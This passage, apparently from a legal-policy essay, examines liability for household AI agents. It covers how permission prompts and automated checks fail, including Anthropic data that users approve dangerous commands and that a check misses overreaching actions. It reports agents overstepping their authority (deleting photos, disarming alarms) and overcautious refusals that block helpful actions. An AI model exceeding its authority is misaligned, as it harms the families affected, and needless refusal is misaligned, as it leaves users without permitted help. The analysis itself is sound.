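| Claude Cowork in Auto mode | Automated check | Asks first, unless Claude is controlling the screen | Automated check |
| Gemini with Google Home | Refuses if the alarm needs a PIN | Does not apply | Allowed |
| OpenClaw | No approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed |

The heating has the weakest protection. Cowork's automated check might well allow the command, because the family asked for a lower bill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the missed cases that Anthropic staff examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

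### An argument that the present rules are enough

An optimist could argue that developers already have enough reason to set good limits. The argument has four premises:

1. The limits prevent much loss at little cost.
2. Users keep them.
3. Developers gain from setting them, through lower liability, a better reputation or higher prices.
4. Courts give developers credit for the limits, but don't shift every loss to a user who switched them off.

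Default limits on an agent's authority don't prevent accidents if users turn them off. Developers also have no reason to annoy customers with limits if they gain nothing from doing so. And if courts always blame the user who changed a setting, a developer can escape liability by adding an off switch and tempting users to use it.

### How much loss the limits prevent

Recoverable deletion would have prevented most of the harm in PHOTOS, and it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. Permission prompts are less reliable. Davidov answered one and still lost the folder, at least temporarily, and the photographer whose drive Antigravity erased in 2025 had turned them off.

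An automated check takes up little of users' time. An early version of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose a household agent takes 10,000 actions a year, ten of which would do harm. At the rates Anthropic measured, the check would stop about eight of the harmful actions and block about 40 harmless ones. The agent can often finish a blocked task another way, so the family may barely notice the blocks. That seems a good trade-off, although Anthropic's data came from programmers' use of an agent, not household use.

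A default that refuses an action outright can send customers to a less strict product, even one from the same company. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* (2025), ElPell asked why Gemini on a smartwatch wouldn't open a garage door. A Google community specialist suggested using the phone app or going back to the older Google Assistant, which still supported such actions.

### When an agent should have acted

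A limit can also cause damage by stopping the agent from helping. Suppose a washing machine hose bursts at 11 p.m. and leaks 10 litres a minute. A leak sensor alerts the agent, which could close the main valve, but its settings require permission and everybody is asleep. By 7 a.m., 4,800 litres have run into the flat below.

The developer can avoid most of this by giving the agent authority in one direction only. Closing a water valve is usually easy to reverse, so the agent could do it immediately and tell the family afterwards, but it would have to ask before opening the valve again. It could also turn the heating up to protect the pipes, but would have no authority to turn it off. One exception is a building where the same pipe feeds the fire sprinklers, because closing the valve there could be more dangerous than leaving it open.

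American negligence law gives developers a reason to limit an agent's authority too much. A company generally has no duty to rescue people from a danger it didn't create, but if it takes on the job of protecting them, it has to do so with reasonable care. A developer that offers leak protection can be sued when the protection fails, whereas one that never connects its agent to the valve probably can't. Google goes further than most in warning people not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause harm "if they fail to start or stop". A developer might reduce its legal risk by not offering an agent that closes the valve nine times out of ten, even though the family might well be better off with it.

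### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding tasks. In each session, the research company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

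The testers rejected only 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the results while promoting its automated mode. A mother who sees "Delete 15,000 family photos?" might be more careful than a contractor who sees an obscure command in someone else's project. Still, household users would have to be far more careful than the testers for a stream of technical prompts to protect them well.

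People seem to pay more attention to rarer and clearer questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of prompts to approve single actions. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found a similar contrast in more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Chrome and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. If a household agent asked for approval only six times a year, in plain words, people might consider each request before answering.

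### Whether people keep the limits

Many heavy users of agents turn off the permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Users may have learned to trust the agent for good reasons, but the prompts then protect the heaviest users least.

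Research on defaults suggests that people often keep the option they are given. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees who had joined shortly before and had to sign up. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) compared two states that let drivers pay less for car insurance if they gave up part of their right to sue. About 20% of drivers chose the full right in New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, while about 75% kept it in Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default.

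These findings are compatible because employees can keep a pension default without doing anything, whereas permission prompts repeatedly interrupt the user. Switching the prompts off therefore takes less effort than leaving them on.

Changing a default too much can make it less effective. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) lowered the default temperature in an office building in winter. A cut of 1°C lowered the temperature people chose by 0.38°C on average. A cut of 2°C had less effect, presumably because more people felt cold and changed the setting.

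Users will probably keep recoverable deletion and a minimum temperature of 10°C in an empty house, because neither gets in their way. They are much less likely to keep a prompt for every action. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user asked to stop approving routine updates to a project list but suggested keeping confirmation for destructive actions.

Nearly all of this evidence about agents comes from programmers, who know where the settings are. Families without that knowledge may keep even an irritating default because they can't find the setting to change it, or they may stop using the agent.

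### What the developer gains

An American developer with a valid liability cap has little legal reason to make deletion recoverable. Suppose again that keeping deleted files for a month costs 50 cents per household a year and prevents $2.50 of expected loss. Under the care formula, liability alone justifies this only if the developer pays at least 20% of the losses. With a $240 cap, it would pay at most 9.6% of the $2,500 loss in PHOTOS, even if every family claimed and won. In the European Union, where the new directive overrides the cap, recoverable deletion would cover its cost once one family in five collected in full.

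A minimum temperature may cost so little that even weak liability gives the developer reason to set one. Suppose that each year it costs the developer 10 cents per household and prevents one accident like HEATING for every 10,000 homes, which reduces the expected loss by $3.80 per home. The American developer's estimated share of the loss was 11% when there was a neighbour below, so the limit would save it about 42 cents for each such home. For a detached house it would save less than a tenth of a cent. A developer that set one default for everyone would save more than it spent if at least a quarter of its customers lived above somebody else.

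Reputation may matter more than either figure. Liability capped at $50 can hardly explain why Amazon requires a code to disarm alarms. Anthropic's American consumer terms also cap its liability, yet the company no longer charges Claude Code subscribers on its consumer plans for the extra computing the automated check uses. It presumably expects some benefit. It reports that business customers who use Auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, so replacing prompts with the check also makes the product more attractive.

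That helps only with limits that customers like or don't notice. A developer can't charge much for a minimum temperature that nobody has heard of, and it loses sales if its agent keeps asking questions. Business customers seem to get stricter defaults. Cowork starts in Manual mode on Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's workplace agents by default require human approval before they change anything (OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*). Unlike a family, a company's IT department can demand this. But the difference may not last, since Anthropic says it plans to make Auto the default in Claude Code for businesses too.

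Liability may even encourage developers to choose a less effective limit. Every time a user clicks "Allow", the developer gains evidence that the user was at fault. If the family in ALARM had approved a prompt without reading it, a jury might have raised the family's share of the fault from 20% to 50%, and in many states the family would then have recovered nothing. An automated check produces no such evidence, so a developer that cared only about lawsuits might prefer frequent prompts that nobody reads, even if an automated check would prevent more harm.

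Since August 2026, Anthropic's experiment has made it harder for a developer to argue in court that it expected people to catch dangerous commands by reading prompts.

### When the user switched the limit off

American courts have long dealt with machines whose owners removed the safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable because the employer had substantially altered the design.

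But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let an injured worker's claim go to trial because the manufacturer had deliberately built its forklift to work with the overhead guard removed. Skip mode resembles the removable guard more than the hole in the gate, since the developer designed it, named it and put it in a menu.

A developer would do better to cite *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined to buy an optional alarm that sounds when a bus reverses, and a bus then reversed into one of its employees. The court said that a manufacturer isn't liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if three conditions hold:

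- The buyer knows the product well and knows that the equipment is available.
- The product is reasonably safe without the equipment in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it.

Unlike a bus company, which knows how its own yard works, a family rarely knows how often an agent deletes the wrong folder. The developer often does. The developer's defence is strongest if the family turned off a single limit after a specific warning, such as "Claude will be able to delete files permanently, and you won't be able to get them back". It is weaker if someone clicked "don't ask again" while trying to rename holiday pictures.

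An off switch for an agent's safeguards isn't in itself a design defect, because some people have good reasons to use one, for example on a spare laptop with nothing on it. It becomes harder to defend when one click removes the protections that work without interrupting the user along with the prompts that do interrupt. The obvious alternative is a mode that stops asking questions but still keeps deleted files recoverable and prevents the agent from disarming alarms. Anthropic's browser agent already bars permanent deletion in every mode, which would help a family prove under the design-defect test that the alternative is practical.

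European law should lead to a similar result. Courts applying the new directive must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and developers can easily foresee that people will switch off prompts, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions begin with them off. The family's own fault can still reduce its compensation. Yao would hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent must check its actions against the user's constraints as it works. A user who turned off the prompts would still benefit from that check.

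Developers also need assurance that tightening a default after an accident won't be used to prove that their product was defective. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements this way. But California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), reasoning that a mass producer would improve its product anyway to avoid further claims.

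### The model product liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for American states to adopt. The Act would make human control part of the definition of a defect. Under section 7(b), a court would have to consider whether people had a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand the model, so that someone could have prevented the harm.

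The right controls depend on how the model operates. If it works interactively with a person, that person should be able to approve each action. If it works under supervision, the supervisor should be able to monitor it and intervene in real time. If it works alone within a defined area, it should have limits set in advance, and somebody should be able to stop it. The court would also consider whether people could intervene in time, given how fast the model acts and whether anyone could reverse its actions.

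Under the best provision for households, having a control that is impractical under realistic conditions doesn't by itself protect the developer. A family could cite Anthropic's experiment to argue that a prompt after every command is such a control. Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

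Section 9(c) would void terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims" under the Act. This ban probably covers liability caps, though a developer could argue that "limit" refers only to the forum. If the caps were void, the American developer in ALARM could owe up to $11,200 instead of $240. The arbitration clauses might survive, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that target them.

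The draft is also an awkward fit for household agents in other ways. It covers a "frontier AI model" that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption without meaningful human control, and it treats the model's developer as the manufacturer. But the company that sells the household agent usually decides whether to include a minimum temperature, and it may have bought the model from another developer. The seller would be liable as a distributor or deployer, while the developer could blame the seller for the missing limit.

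The definition of a deployer also includes people who use a model for themselves. The family in HEATING could therefore share full liability for the neighbour's $8,000 if the model was defective and the family's own conduct helped cause the flood. This contradicts the Future of Life Institute's own two-page summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which states in one place that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers". Legislators who copy the definition could fix this by exempting households.

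### Insurance priced by agency

An insurer could reward developers for limiting their agents if it could measure how independently each agent behaves. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring this from inside the model. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how fixed a system's preferences are), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how hard it keeps trying when something blocks it).

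The method relies on probes, which are simple statistical tools that researchers train to read a property from the numbers inside a model as it works. Researchers can also find a direction in which to push those numbers to make the property stronger or weaker. A developer could then set each property with a slider from −1 to 1. Insurers would charge more for agents with high settings in sensitive uses, and regulators could require a minimum amount of cover.

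Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs testing. Even if it works, it measures something that only partly explains household accidents. In ALARM, the agent sent one wrong command, which didn't require persistence or fixed preferences, although an agent set to act less independently might have asked first. An insurer would learn more, and spend less, by checking whether the agent can disarm the alarm at all.

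The insurer would also need access to the model's internal workings, which a small developer that rents its model can't provide. As long as liability caps remain in force, the insurer has almost no savings to pass on in a case like ALARM, so better measurement wouldn't help much unless the law changed.

### A fixed split, as for bank transfers

American law already divides losses from stolen bank cards between the customer and the bank with little argument about fault. A customer who reports the card missing within two business days of discovering it is gone pays no more than $50. A slower report can raise this to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, these limits no longer apply to later transfers. Otherwise the bank bears the rest of the loss, even if the customer carelessly wrote the PIN on the card,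 and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

A similar law for household agents might make the family pay the first $500 when an agent acts outside its instructions and the developer pay the rest, without anyone having to prove a defect. The developer would owe $13,500 in ALARM and $2,000 in PHOTOS. Even if only 30% of families claimed in ALARM, the developer would still bear about 29% of the losses, which is more than the 25% share needed to justify the tests.

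Experience with cash machines suggests that such a rule can change behaviour. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore explain that American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a withdrawal, while British banks could usually leave the burden of proof on the customer. British banks then became careless and suffered more fraud. The comparison covers only a few countries, but a developer that can point to a click on "Allow" is in a similar position to the British banks.

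The hardest part would be deciding which actions are unauthorised. Disarming the alarm in ALARM was clearly unauthorised. In HEATING, the developer would say that the agent did what the family asked, which was to lower the bill. Bank law has the same weakness, since a customer who is tricked into sending money has usually authorised the payment.

Britain has partly solved this problem for bank fraud. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making certain transfers within the UK. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, though they can make the customer bear up to £100 of the loss. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose this protection, unless they were vulnerable. A law on agents could likewise split the cost of a burst pipe between the agent's developer and the thermostat's maker, without first deciding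 which of them should have included a minimum temperature.

A fixed split of losses would bring problems that banks don't have. A bank knows how much money left the account, but a developer can't easily check what a burglar took. Some families would blame the agent for files they had deleted themselves, so the developer would need reliable logs. A start-up might not be able to pay, and free software may have nobody to bill for the loss.

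Families might also become careless if they never paid more than $500. Legislators could raise a family's share to $2,000, for example, if the family had switched off a specific limit after a plain warning. That would give families a reason to leave the limit on. In ALARM, the developer would still pay $12,000 if the family had turned it off.
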